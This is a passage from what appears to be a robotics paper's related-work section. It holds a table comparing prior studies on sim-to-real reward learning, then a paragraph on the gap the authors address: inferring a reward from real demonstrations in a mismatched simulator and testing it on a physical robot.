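| Deng and Hanna | none needed, but real runs with known rewards | simulator | real robots | learned from the known rewards |
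| Han and colleagues | the same real arm | the real arm | the real arm | learned |
| Wang and colleagues | simulated experts, then a few real ones | simulator | real arms | learned in the simulator |

None of these six infers a reward from real demonstrations inside a mismatched simulator and then tests the policy on a physical robot. Takebayashi and colleagues did all of this with a four-legged robot, but their reward came from a discriminator used to make one policy imitate the demonstrations, which is different from learning a reward that a second robot could use.
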